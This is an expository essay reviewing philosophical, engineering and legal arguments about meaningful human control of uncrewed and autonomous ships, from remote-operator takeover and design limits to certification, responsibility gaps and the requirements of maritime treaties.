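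If the operator had less time than this, Johnsen and Park would not blame them for the accident. They want investigators who find "human error" to go on to examine the design. They reject the popular claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents, which has no scientific basis. But they also say that, after a discussion with the design expert Don Norman, they assumed at the outset that poor design causes 80% of accidents. The studies they cite put that share at 40–50%.

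### A ferry with two people ashore

Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, including Johnsen, applied this kind of analysis in *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control* (2023) to a small battery ferry planned for the Norwegian town of Florø. The ferry would carry up to 25 passengers on a 2.6-kilometre crossing, normally with no crew on board. Software would navigate, keep a lookout, dock the ferry and count the passengers. A safety supervisor ashore would monitor the ferry and respond to calls and alarms, while a second person ashore would support the supervisor and coordinate outside help.

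The team compared the plan with Norwegian rules for passenger ships and noted where it departed from them. They then divided the work in each emergency among the software, the supervisor and the operations centre, and broke it into steps of gathering information, deciding and acting. Wherever one of the three depended on another, the team recorded what information had to pass between them. From this analysis they derived the procedures and what the displays had to contain.

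The ferry's four fallback states would be staying at the quay, going to the nearest quay, holding its position and dropping anchor. In an emergency, the supervisor could reach the ferry within minutes in a dedicated boat, look after the passengers, and steer the ferry with a portable joystick or tow it to shore. The ferry would therefore sail only in weather the boat could handle.

This is a serious attempt to give one person awareness, authority and the means to intervene. But the supervisor seems able to steer by hand only once on board, and a fire or a sinking might rule out all four fallback states.

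The arrangement is also expensive. Thieme and colleagues concede that assigning two people to one small ferry makes little commercial sense, and they expect the centre to support several ferries in future. Sharing the centre would spread the cost, but a supervisor with one boat could board only one ferry at a time.

### Relying on people when they are least engaged

Supporters of this view raise the main objection themselves. In Johnsen's words, people have to step in "precisely when they are least engaged". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system automates, the more training its operators need for the rare occasions when they must intervene. Johnsen and Park add, drawing on later work by Peter Hancock, that watching a reliable machine is monotonous and dulls attention, while a crisis demands a quick and skilled response. If Bainbridge and Hancock are right,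 a person may be a poor safeguard in an emergency.

Johnsen replies that companies must design the role properly from the start. In Aarset's *Book Review* (2026), he argues that removing people from the bridge or the control loop does not in itself make a ship safe. Unforeseen situations would remain, and nobody would be there to deal with them. Park wants displays that keep operators engaged during routine monitoring and help them notice warning signs, anticipate what comes next and compare possible responses.

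The reply is convincing against companies that keep an operator for show, but less so against someone who would drop the role, because it assumes good design can keep a bored person ready to act. Johnsen and Park's best evidence is aviation's safety record, but an airliner has two pilots on board who are responsible for only that aircraft. *Safety by Design* also draws on the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which the aviation industry failed to fit the technology to the people using it.

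The record on alarms is also discouraging. Good standards have existed for years, yet when the Norwegian petroleum regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, it criticized all but one installation. Better enforcement might fix that, and Johnsen and Park want regulators to make human-factors methods compulsory. Until companies apply those methods more reliably, a regulator has good reason to ask for proof that a particular operator can take over a particular ship in time.

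An operator can't take over without a connection to the vessel, even if the operator's role is perfectly designed. On this view, nobody has meaningful control of an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for hours, no matter how skilled its operators are or how carefully they planned the mission.

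## The case for control through design limits and certification

People can also control a vessel by deciding, before it leaves, what it may do, where it may go and how it should behave if it can't stay within those limits. On this view, a ship that has lost contact with shore may still be under meaningful human control, because it is following decisions that people made earlier and will answer for. The MASS Code's operational envelopes and fallback states work this way, although the Code also calls for someone to be ready to take over. Most of the theory comes from philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, who usually write about weapons and cars.

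### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can control a machine from far away and long in advance if two conditions hold. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, but can't make himself go outside, does not respond to reasons in the required way. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

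The **tracking** condition requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Its behaviour must change if those reasons change, or if the facts change in a way that matters to them. A system can therefore produce good results and still fail the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

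The relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator, so a ship that rejects an operator's dangerous order could still meet the condition. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack using a weapon they know cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control of it and deserves the blame.

The **tracing** condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Tracing also allows responsibility to rest on an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible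 for having chosen to drink before driving.

### A cargo ship in fog

Suppose a cargo ship with nobody on board is following a coast in thick fog when its link to shore fails. The ship slows and holds position until the link returns, and no accident follows. Someone watching from another vessel could not see the facts that determine whether people controlled the ship during that time.

The ship passes the tracking test if it slowed because people want it to avoid vessels it may not detect in time, and if it would have acted differently where that reason required a different action. In a shipping lane, it should move clear before stopping, if the traffic allows. If a current is carrying it towards rocks, it should anchor or head for open water. The ship fails if its software stops it whenever the link drops. Stopping happened to be right in this fog, but the ship would also have stopped in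 the middle of the lane. It also fails if its sensors register fog as an empty horizon, because then it isn't responding to the facts.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if it had a separate lane. Similarly, a ship that can respond to trouble only by stopping might remain under meaningful control if people confined it to sheltered water with no through traffic, where stopping is safe. This is the theory's most useful practical idea, because limits on where a ship goes can make up for abilities its software lacks.

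The example also raises a difficulty, because what the master wants may change while the link is down. If the coastguard wanted the area cleared for a search, the master would want the ship to move but could not command it to, and the ship would keep following the master's intentions from when it sailed. Later work in this tradition separates *proximal* reasons, such as a driver's reason to brake now, from *distal* ones, such as the plan to get home safely. Anyone who says that people control the ship while the link is down has to accept that responding to distal reasons is enough during that time.

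Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue for putting distal reasons first, although they write about AI agents rather than vehicles. They imagine a software secretary that declines meetings for a busy professor. Each refusal makes sense, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision. Someone approving the refusals one at a time could easily miss the pattern. The professor has to state what matters beforehand and then check the record against it. A ship could likewise make a series of sensible course changes that together take it into a fishing fleet.

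Whether a ship meets the tracing condition depends on the people involved. It does if, for example, the master ashore knows how much wind and current the ship can withstand while holding position, has practised responding to a lost link, and accepts responsibility for the outcome. The master can do nothing during the failure, but responsibility traces back to the decision to sail.

The condition isn't met if one person has the knowledge and another has the sense of responsibility. Suppose the programmer knows that the ship can't hold position in a current above two knots, but assumes that the master will decide where to use it. The master knows that this decision is the master's to make, but believes the ship can hold position anywhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. A programmer who had both the knowledge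 and the sense of responsibility would close the gap, whether or not the law could treat that person as the master.

Naming a responsible master in the ship's documents would not be enough either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this point about autonomous weapons, arguing that procedures may require commanders to understand a weapon without giving them the means to do so. They were responding to the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures could keep such weapons under control. In their view, users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. On the cargo ship, the master should be able to find out before departure what the ship will do if the link fails on each part of the route.

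### Turning the conditions into checks

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, tries to make the two conditions usable by engineers. He reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, along with related ideas such as certification, and derived nine principles. He doesn't apply them to ships, but most could be turned into something an inspector can check.

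| Principle | What it asks for | Possible check on a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Distal and proximal control | Distinguish people who act on the system now from those who shape it over time | Easy: compare the company's list of roles with what people actually do |
| Tracing | A person with knowledge, the ability to act and a sense of responsibility | Mostly: interview the master and run a lost-link exercise |
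| Tracking | Behaviour that responds to human reasons | Partly: change the conditions in a simulator and compare the ship's responses |
| Whole-system view | Attention to every subsystem and how they interact | Mostly: test the ship, link and shore centre together |
| Design and evaluation | Use of the concept both before and after the system enters service | Easy: read the design reviews and operating reports |
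| Updating | Learning by users and software, and deliberate changes by designers or regulators | Easy: follow one incident through to a change in software or training |
| Broad involvement | A part for everyone with a relevant stake | Partly: attendance is easy to record, influence is not |
| Joint control | Clear roles for person and machine | Easy: ask operators who controls each function, then check |
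| Redundancy | Backups where a failure could be catastrophic | Mostly: disconnect equipment and watch what happens |

Calvert's framework then arranges the people and things that influence the system by their distance from it. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre, surrounded by the designers, the people who train users, and the physical surroundings. Government, regulators and society are furthest out. When the cargo ship loses its link, the remote supervisor can no longer influence it, but the builder's settings and the flag State's limits still shape what it does. If the ship stops in a bad place, the builder can change how it responds to a lost link, or the flag State can narrow the permitted waters.

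An engineer applying the framework would list the subsystems, identify the people near to and far from the machine, trace the chain of control between them, and work out how the machine's behaviour will follow human reasons. Calvert concedes that this last step is harder to capture and leaves it to the detailed design of each system. His only worked example is a short one about medical diagnosis, so nobody yet knows how well the framework would work at sea.

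The table also carries a risk, because several of the easiest checks concern documents and organisation, and a company could pass all of those even if its ship stops in the shipping lane. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their approach makes it easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. An inspector short of time would do better to start with the simulator and the disconnected equipment.

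### Certification in place of control over each decision

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that people often decide badly under pressure, so asking them to approve each attack gives little real control. In 1994, for example, American pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors had contributed.

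Cummings would put human judgement earlier, at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed forces buying the weapon would prove through rigorous testing that it identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She also wants to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

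For a ship, a senior person at the company might certify that a voyage is acceptable in certain waters and weather, and the builder would have to prove that the ship could handle those conditions. Cummings thought autonomous weapons were ready only where uncertainty was low. A Tomahawk missile aimed at a well-mapped building met her standard, but weapons that had to identify moving targets did not. By the same reasoning, a shuttle between two quays in quiet water could be certified well before a ship that crosses fishing grounds.

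Part of Cummings's argument applies poorly to ships. She stresses that even an attentive person takes about half a second to react, which matters against an incoming rocket, but two ships on a collision course usually have minutes. Certification can also move a mistake to an earlier stage without removing it. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because maps were faulty and a review missed the error. Cummings correctly notes that the line of accountability was clear, but that didn't prevent the deaths. Similarly, if a company certified a route using a bad chart, every ship on that route could pass too close to the same rock.

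Calvert argues that certification is part of meaningful human control, not an alternative to it. He places it under tracing because the certifier is a person with a role in the chain. That seems right only if the certifier understands the ship and expects to answer for it. An inspector who checks the paperwork and assumes the owner is responsible would leave the same gap in responsibility as the programmer who relies on the master.

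Cummings also admitted that engineers did not yet have the methods to apply her standard. They did not know how to test machine-learning systems for errors in unforeseen conditions. She showed an image classifier that failed on vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side. Image recognition has improved since 2019, but a certificate still has to cover situations that nobody has tested.

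### Measuring responsiveness to reasons

A fair objection is that nobody can tell from inspecting a ship's software whether it responds to human reasons. This is a serious problem for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because their condition requires that the responsiveness be demonstrable, and no ship could meet that requirement without a way to measure it.

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's driving decisions respond to human considerations. The researchers gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a scene in which a self-driving car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. They asked each model what the car should do, with and without a list of 13 considerations such as safety, legality and comfort, and repeated each set-up 30 times. They then varied the situation using the best set-up, for example by changing how soon the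 car would meet oncoming traffic. Stating the considerations moved the decisions towards what experts recommended, but the model responded unevenly to changes in the situation.

Engineers could test the cargo ship in much the same way, by simulating the lost link many times, changing the visibility, traffic, depth or current one at a time, and checking whether the response changes when it should. This would soon reveal a ship that always stops. However, the test covers only the factors that engineers think to vary, and it needs a correct answer for comparison. Most of the experts behind the *CARE-Drive* benchmark favoured overtaking the cyclist even though it was illegal, so a model that obeyed the law counted as wrong. A maritime regulator could hardly adopt such a benchmark without first deciding whose reasons should prevail.

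*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' sense of control with measures of their behaviour in a driving simulator. This method could help evaluate remote operation, but it would reveal little about a ship that has lost contact with its operators.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the framework is ambiguous about which reasons a system should respond to. As Baum and colleagues summarise his argument, a system should respond to considerations that count for or against an action, not just to whatever motivates its user. But everyone has a reason not to ram a fishing boat, so a ship's response to that reason doesn't show who is responsible for the ship. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a role, as a master's duty to other vessels does. That helps when the roles are clear,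 but they may not be on an uncrewed ship.

### Responsibility spread over many people

A software supplier, a shipbuilder, a classification society, an operating company, a flag State and a master may all have contributed to what the cargo ship did in the fog. If each assumes the others are responsible, nobody meets the tracing condition.

David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction, accepts this in a 2023 TU Delft interview, *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone*. He says that responsibility can become diffuse when software passes through many hands, and that "at least one" person often means organisations and groups in practice. He says all of them should be aware of their responsibility. If they aren't, the system is no longer under meaningful control, in his view, and nobody should pretend to its users that it is. A regulator could use this to recognise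 when control has failed, but Abbink's answer doesn't explain how to restore it.

Abbink also wants people's responsibility to be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. In his group's simulation studies of automated driving, people held the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. A master ashore could likewise be blamed for an accident that only the builder could have prevented.

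Baum and colleagues offer a fuller reply, arguing that each person's responsibility need not shrink as more people share it. If the cargo ship hit a fishing boat, the master and the builder could each be fully answerable to the boat's crew. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation, even if they did nothing wrong. They deserve blame only if they can neither justify what they did nor give a good excuse. This is compatible with Abbink's demand for proportion, since a master who set reasonable limits would have to explain them but would not deserve blame.

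However, Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge and say that it needs further work before it covers several decision-makers or an institution. An uncrewed cargo ship would probably involve several decision-makers and a shipping company.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

The hardest objection to control in advance comes from people who want someone ready to take over, who argue that designers can't foresee everything. Baum and colleagues reply that a person who could have taken precautions against a *type* of harm remains answerable even if nobody could have predicted the particular event. Their reply establishes who must explain an accident to the people harmed, but it doesn't help prevent the accident.

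They also propose two safeguards. The system can hand control back to a person when it meets something new or is too uncertain, and people can review what it did and revise its limits. If the link is lost, the system can't hand back control, and the review helps only on later voyages.

Design limits for ships don't have to list every possible cause of trouble. A ship could slow down and keep clear of others whenever it detects conditions it wasn't designed for. This covers many surprises, but only those the ship can detect. If its software misses an obstacle altogether, the ship will continue at full speed and report no problem.

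When a vessel has no crew on board and no communications link, nobody can take over, so even people who insist on human takeover must rely on decisions made earlier. Baum and colleagues themselves see limits set in advance as a complement to intervention, not a replacement for it. Whether these limits amount to meaningful control when people cannot intervene is still disputed.

Baum and colleagues argue that a high-risk system should not be deployed until people can state their reasons in a form it can follow, inspect its behaviour against those reasons and correct it. By that standard, a good safety record would not settle that dispute. Even a ship that had never had an accident might have to stay in port if nobody could show that it was avoiding accidents for the right reasons.

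## The case for relying on demonstrated safety where control is impracticable

Albrecht and colleagues, most of whom work at the German Aerospace Center, would probably allow that ship to sail. They agree with those who insist on human takeover that limits set in advance are not meaningful human control. But they conclude that some vessels cannot be under meaningful human control, and that convincing evidence of safety can be enough to allow some of these to operate.

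### Responsibility gaps

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do and so cannot be responsible for the results. One of his examples was a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that it will eventually work well, but cannot predict where it will send a lift in a particular situation. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

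Königs (2022) adds in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a responsibility gap exists only if the system's autonomy is the reason nobody can fairly be blamed. If a cargo ship sinks a yacht because lightning has destroyed the ship's radar, there may be nobody to blame, but this is not a responsibility gap.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in emergencies, summarises the four kinds of responsibility gap that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. There is a culpability gap if nobody can be blamed, moral and public accountability gaps if nobody can explain why the harm happened, and an active responsibility gap if nobody was in a position to prevent it. Evidence that a ship is safe makes a collision less likely, and the records behind that evidence may help to explain one. The evidence does not narrow the culpability gap,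 which is the one Albrecht and colleagues mostly have in mind.

### The conflict between autonomy and control

In outline, their argument runs:

1. A responsibility gap closes only if a person is close enough to each ethically weighty decision to be genuinely responsible for it.
2. That person must also have the expertise to judge the decision.
3. People want highly autonomous systems because these work without such a person. The systems promise greater speed, accuracy and safety, and can deal with unexpected problems in unfamiliar places.
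4. Putting the person back either limits the system's performance or, if the system keeps its performance, leaves the person with no real control.
5. A system therefore cannot be both highly autonomous and under meaningful human control.
6. At sea, and especially under water, poor communication makes it hard to involve a person even where that would be worth the cost.

Better satellite links would help only with the sixth step. Even with a good link, a remote operator would miss some of what an officer on board can feel and hear, such as how the ship responds to the waves or when a machine sounds wrong, because current sensors do not fully capture it. Albrecht and colleagues think a remote operator could still intervene meaningfully without this information, but perhaps less safely. A ship run from shore might therefore have a responsible person in control and still be more dangerous than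 a crewed one.

The fourth step is weaker for ships than for faster machines. A cargo ship on an open coast may change course only a few times an hour, so waiting for someone to approve each change would not slow it much. The paper also lists removing people from dangerous work among the main benefits of autonomy at sea, but a remote operator in an office is out of danger too. The owner's main losses from requiring approval would be the savings on staff and any safety gained by keeping human mistakes out of the decision.

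### When a person only appears to be in control

In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a person presses a button whenever a light comes on. This is **rubber-stamping**, which means accepting a machine's decisions without being able to assess them properly. The operator may lack the expertise or time to assess them, or feel under pressure not to slow the system down.

An operator who rubber-stamps decisions may still get the blame. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) call an operator a "liability sink" if they absorb the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. They argue that a badly designed approval step leaves a responsibility gap in place and hides it by making someone nominally responsible.

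Automation bias affects operators who can assess the decision but give the machine's output too much weight, even against their own better judgement. For example, an experienced navigator may suspect from a ferry's lights that it will pass too close, but take no action because the screen shows a safe distance. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes this from a lack of situational awareness. A better camera might fix the lack of awareness without correcting the navigator's misplaced trust in the screen.

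More time and training should reduce rubber-stamping. Automation bias is harder to deal with because, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, it works subconsciously. But they conclude only that control is "not trivial" to achieve even with expert operators, not that it is impossible. Johnsen and Park, who want a person to be able to take over, would treat both problems as faults for designers to fix.

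### What follows for ships

The conclusion depends on whether avoiding responsibility gaps is essential. Where it is, using highly autonomous systems is unethical, however safe they are, and people should make the decisions, with software that advises them or takes over parts of the work that are not ethically critical. In less ethically demanding uses, highly autonomous systems may be acceptable under other forms of human oversight, if they can be shown to be safe enough.

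Even in those less demanding uses, Albrecht and colleagues do not propose that safe ships sail without any oversight. A company might still decide when and how to use the ship, for instance, and leave individual decisions to the software. They also quote the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which call for more extensive testing and stricter governance when there is less human oversight.

Albrecht and colleagues do not say how much safety is sufficient, or what to compare it with. The MASS Code uses the conventional ship as its standard, but a remotely operated ship might be the fairer comparison if that is the realistic alternative. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, they wrote that if self-driving cars or highly automated aircraft were clearly safe enough, it would be difficult to say what ethical barrier remained. The 2025 version extends this claim to maritime vehicles.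 The claim depends on such vehicles being safe, and the paper offers no safety data for any vessel.

### If control can come before departure

The first step, that someone must be close to each important decision, is the most disputed. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can control a machine by choosing beforehand where, when and within what limits it will operate. He writes mainly about weapons. He calls the demand for control at the moment of decision a "ban in disguise" because no fully autonomous system could meet it.

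Wood imagines a thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature to suit. The owner can set it only in the early morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. In his view, the thermostat was under meaningful human control throughout, and the owner forgot about the colleague. By the same reasoning, a company that sends an uncrewed survey vessel through a crowded fishing ground still has control of the vessel but exercises it badly.

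This disagreement is partly about words. *Meaningful human command* (2023) prefers the term "command" for directives that people give an autonomous weapon before deployment. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* counts human control as meaningful if it covers a mission's purpose, boundaries and morally significant classifications, even if it doesn't cover every drone movement. The definition matters because, if control beforehand is enough, a highly autonomous ship could be under meaningful human control even where the ethical stakes are high, and there would be no general reason to forbid it.

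Some of the conflict remains under the looser definition. Albrecht and colleagues discuss systems that find creative solutions to unexpected problems, and they accept that nobody can fully predict what such systems will do. Wood's kind of control depends on knowing a machine's weaknesses well enough to keep it away from situations it can't handle, and he excludes systems that go on learning while in use. A ferry with fixed software that crosses the same harbour every day could be under control in his sense, but a ship that has to improvise in unfamiliar waters probably could not. The Genbu, which runs regularly between Kobe and Tokyo, is closer to the ferry. The argument is therefore sound for a much smaller group of vessels than Albrecht and colleagues suppose.

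Albrecht and colleagues also say that meaningful human control is the only answer to responsibility gaps that anyone has developed. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, lists several others. He and Tonkens have argued that a person can voluntarily accept blame for a machine's actions in advance, and Kiener has argued that a person can do so afterwards. The head of a shipping company could do either without operating the ship. Accepting blame probably does not make someone deserve it, but the people harmed would at least have someone to answer to them.

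### A tanker and a ferry

Albrecht and colleagues never define "less ethically demanding". Their examples of transport heading towards autonomy include the passenger ferry Zeam and the container ship Yara Birkeland. Yet they also say that responsibility gaps matter particularly "where human well-being is at stake", as it is on any passenger ferry.

The most plausible reading relies on their distinction between safety risks, such as collisions, and what they call non-technical risks, such as the loss of responsibility or dignity. Better engineering reduces only the safety risks. On this reading, a use would be ethically demanding if its non-technical risks were serious, regardless of how much damage an accident could do. A tanker might count as less demanding, because the main worry is that it will run aground, and better navigation makes that less likely.

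This doesn't quite work for the tanker. After a large oil spill, people along the coast would want someone to answer for it, and their claim to that grows with the damage. The need for responsibility thus depends partly on how bad an accident could be. The paper also suggests that autonomous cargo transport might eliminate human exposure to risk. That may be true of the crew, but people in fishing boats and coastal towns would still be exposed.

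A tanker's safety is also harder to demonstrate. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a type of ship has a serious accident less than once in 100 years of service. If accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, ships of that type would need about 300 years of combined service without a serious accident. Thirty identical ferries could accumulate that in ten years. For tankers, the regulator might reasonably ask for less than one serious accident in 1,000 years, and 100 identical tankers would then need 30 years. A major software update during that time would make it less certain how much the earlier years proved.

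A new type of large ship cannot build up a sufficient safety record before it enters service, so its owner would have to rely heavily on simulation and analysis. The case for relying on demonstrated safety is strongest for small, slow craft that do the same job many times and can do little damage, such as a survey boat in a closed area, but people also worry least about control over these craft.

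### Whether someone has to be to blame

Even a very safe ferry will eventually have an accident, and there may be nobody to blame for it. Albrecht and colleagues accept this in less demanding uses without explaining why it is tolerable, though other philosophers have tried to explain it.

Königs argues that autonomy excuses much less than people fear. He describes an engineer who sends out a vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, without trying to anticipate the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is to blame because she was careless. A responsibility gap could therefore arise only when everyone had taken proper care, and companies would still have a reason to be careful. He also separates blame from the duty to compensate, so a shipowner might owe money to an injured passenger without having done anything wrong.

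Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity has to bother someone to be a calamity. He adds that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do, so asking engineers to take more care does not solve the problem. The first reply shows that a gap is undesirable but not how much it matters. The second depends on a strict, "free-will-like" sense of autonomy, which hardly describes a ferry whose software can only choose a course and speed between two quays. His advice to companies is more useful. He says they should publicly accept the consequences before they release such machines, because afterwards they can say that the machine's decision was not theirs.

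Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. When an accident seems to leave blame unassigned, they say, either someone is indirectly to blame, such as a negligent designer, or nobody is. For example, a careful, sober driver may hit someone because the sun was in her eyes, and nobody is to blame. They also offer a formal proof. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can't be a reason to do the impossible, so fitting blame can always be assigned. The proof is unlikely to persuade many people, because anyone who thinks a death can call for blame even when nobody deserves it will reject the first premise.

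Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's positive proposal is more persuasive. The real danger, in their view, is a "control gap", in which a machine has less control over its behaviour than it morally should and so exposes others to unacceptable risk. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps. They can do so through meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control or, in theory, making the machine a moral agent. Human control is thus one of several ways to make a ship safe enough. This supports relying on demonstrated safety better than Albrecht and colleagues do, because it explains why a safe ship without an operator need not be missing anything. However, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, so the ship may have to be safer than one with a human crew.

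Ryan and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think responsibility gaps should be addressed. They want to protect operators and engineers from unfair blame and make sure that organisations learn from accidents, not to punish more people. A safety case can hinder these aims as well as help, because a company may use it after an accident as evidence that it took proper care, which makes the company harder to hold responsible.

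Their remedy is to write down, during development, who is responsible for each task that affects safety, and then to look for tasks assigned to nobody, to two people, or to someone who hasn't been told. They tried the method on the fatal Uber test-car crash. On an autonomous ferry, one safety task would be deciding whether the wind is too strong to sail. If the operating company believes the software makes this decision, and the developer believes the company does, nobody is making it, even if the ferry has never had an accident.

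## Whether the law of the sea requires a human in command

The treaties that bind flag States refer throughout to masters, officers and crews, so a flag State might be unable to let a ship sail with nobody in control of it, even if convinced that the ship would be safe. None of these treaties mentions meaningful human control. Their drafters assumed that ships had people on board, and lawyers disagree about how much of that assumption is legally binding.

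The table gives the most defensible reading of the main provisions.

| Provision | Requirement, in short | Is a person ashore enough? | Is software alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS Article 94 | Proper manning, with a qualified master and officers in charge | Probably | No |
| UNCLOS Article 98 and SOLAS V/33 | The master helps people in distress | Partly: the master can send the ship but can't lift anyone out of the water | No |
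| COLREG Rule 2 | The precautions of ordinary seamanship | Yes | Possibly |
| COLREG Rule 5 | A proper look-out by sight and hearing | Probably, with cameras and microphones | Doubtful on the wording, arguable on the purpose |
| SOLAS V/14 | Sufficient and efficient manning | If the flag State agrees | Doubtful |
| SOLAS V/34-1 | Nobody may restrict the master's judgement on safety | Yes | No |
| STCW VIII/2 | The officer of the watch is on the bridge or in a directly associated location | Only if a shore centre counts as such a location | No |

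### Rules that presuppose people

UNCLOS Article 94 requires flag States to ensure that each ship is "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications, but it does not require the master to be on board. A qualified person in an office can be in charge of a ship in the ordinary sense, much as a master asleep in a cabin is in charge while an officer keeps the watch. Software cannot be the master, because the STCW convention defines a master as "the person having command of a ship". Article 94 also refers to officers in the plural, so a single supervisor would probably not be enough.

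SOLAS regulation V/14 is more flexible. It requires ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently manned", so a flag State could argue that a small vessel on a simple route needs nobody on board.

COLREG Rule 2 gives owners, masters and crews no excuse for neglecting a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" requires, but it does not require anyone to be in a particular place. Software might meet this standard of seamanship if it slowed down in fog and gave fishing boats room, as a good navigator would. The second half of the rule is harder to meet, because a vessel may have to break the other rules to avoid immediate danger. Developers would have to show that their software recognises such cases, which are rare and difficult to list in advance.

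The wording of COLREG Rule 5 is a bigger obstacle to software. A look-out "by sight and hearing" seems to call for eyes and ears, and the rule mentions other available means, such as radar, as an addition. A person ashore using cameras and microphones does see and hear, though less well than someone on the bridge. Software satisfies the rule only if image recognition counts as sight, or if it is enough to fulfil the rule's purpose, a full appraisal of the risk of collision. The IMO's MASS Code requires compliance with COLREG and gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, but it also allows a navigation system to maintain situational awareness autonomously. The IMO seems to assume that such a system can comply with Rule 5, but does not explain how.

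SOLAS regulation V/34-1 protects masters from commercial pressure by forbidding the owner or anyone else to block a decision that the master judges necessary to protect life or the marine environment. A master ashore has the same protection, and the Code expects companies to preserve the master's "overriding authority". But a master who works near the owner's managers may find that authority harder to use.

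Software that refuses a master's order for good moral reasons could still be under meaningful human control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, but the company that installed it may have restricted the master in breach of SOLAS.

Friedman argues that even the UNCLOS definition of pollution assumes human involvement, because it refers to something people introduce into the sea. She suggests that if an autonomous ship spilled oil without human intervention, the spill might not count as pollution, and some of the duties of States might not apply. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because the definition also covers indirect introduction, and a company that sends a tanker to sea at least indirectly introduces any oil the tanker spills.

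### Mandrioli's search for a principle

Mandrioli asks whether provisions like these amount to a general principle that navigation must be under meaningful human control. If so, a ship without such control would be unlawful, however safe it was.

He first considers customary law, which comes from what States do and accept as binding. He finds no State or international organisation that has claimed such a principle for navigation. States that answered a questionnaire about autonomous ships from the Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers, did not raise it either. He concludes that no customary rule is developing.

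Lawyers who want human control of weapons face a similar lack of customary law, and some rely on the Martens clause. This provision in the laws of war protects people under "the principles of humanity" when no specific rule applies. Mandrioli therefore looks for existing treaty provisions that might implicitly require a human in command at sea.

In his view, the rules on manning, look-out and seamanship do not require a human in command. They assume that people are on board because people were the only way to navigate safely when States wrote the rules. Their purpose is safety, which an equally safe technology would also serve. He compares autonomous ships to new kinds of road vehicle, which may fit badly with the traffic rules without being illegal. It would be circular to infer a ban on autonomous ships from the fact that ships have always needed people.

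Mandrioli thinks the rules about the master are different. Besides Article 94 and the rescue duties, various treaties make masters responsible for reporting pollution, sending danger messages, supervising survival craft and looking after the crew's working conditions. He argues that these rules all put an individual in control of the ship and make that individual responsible. Technology might replace a look-out, but it can't fulfil that aim without a responsible person. He cautiously concludes that it is "not absurd" to think the law of the sea already requires meaningful human control.

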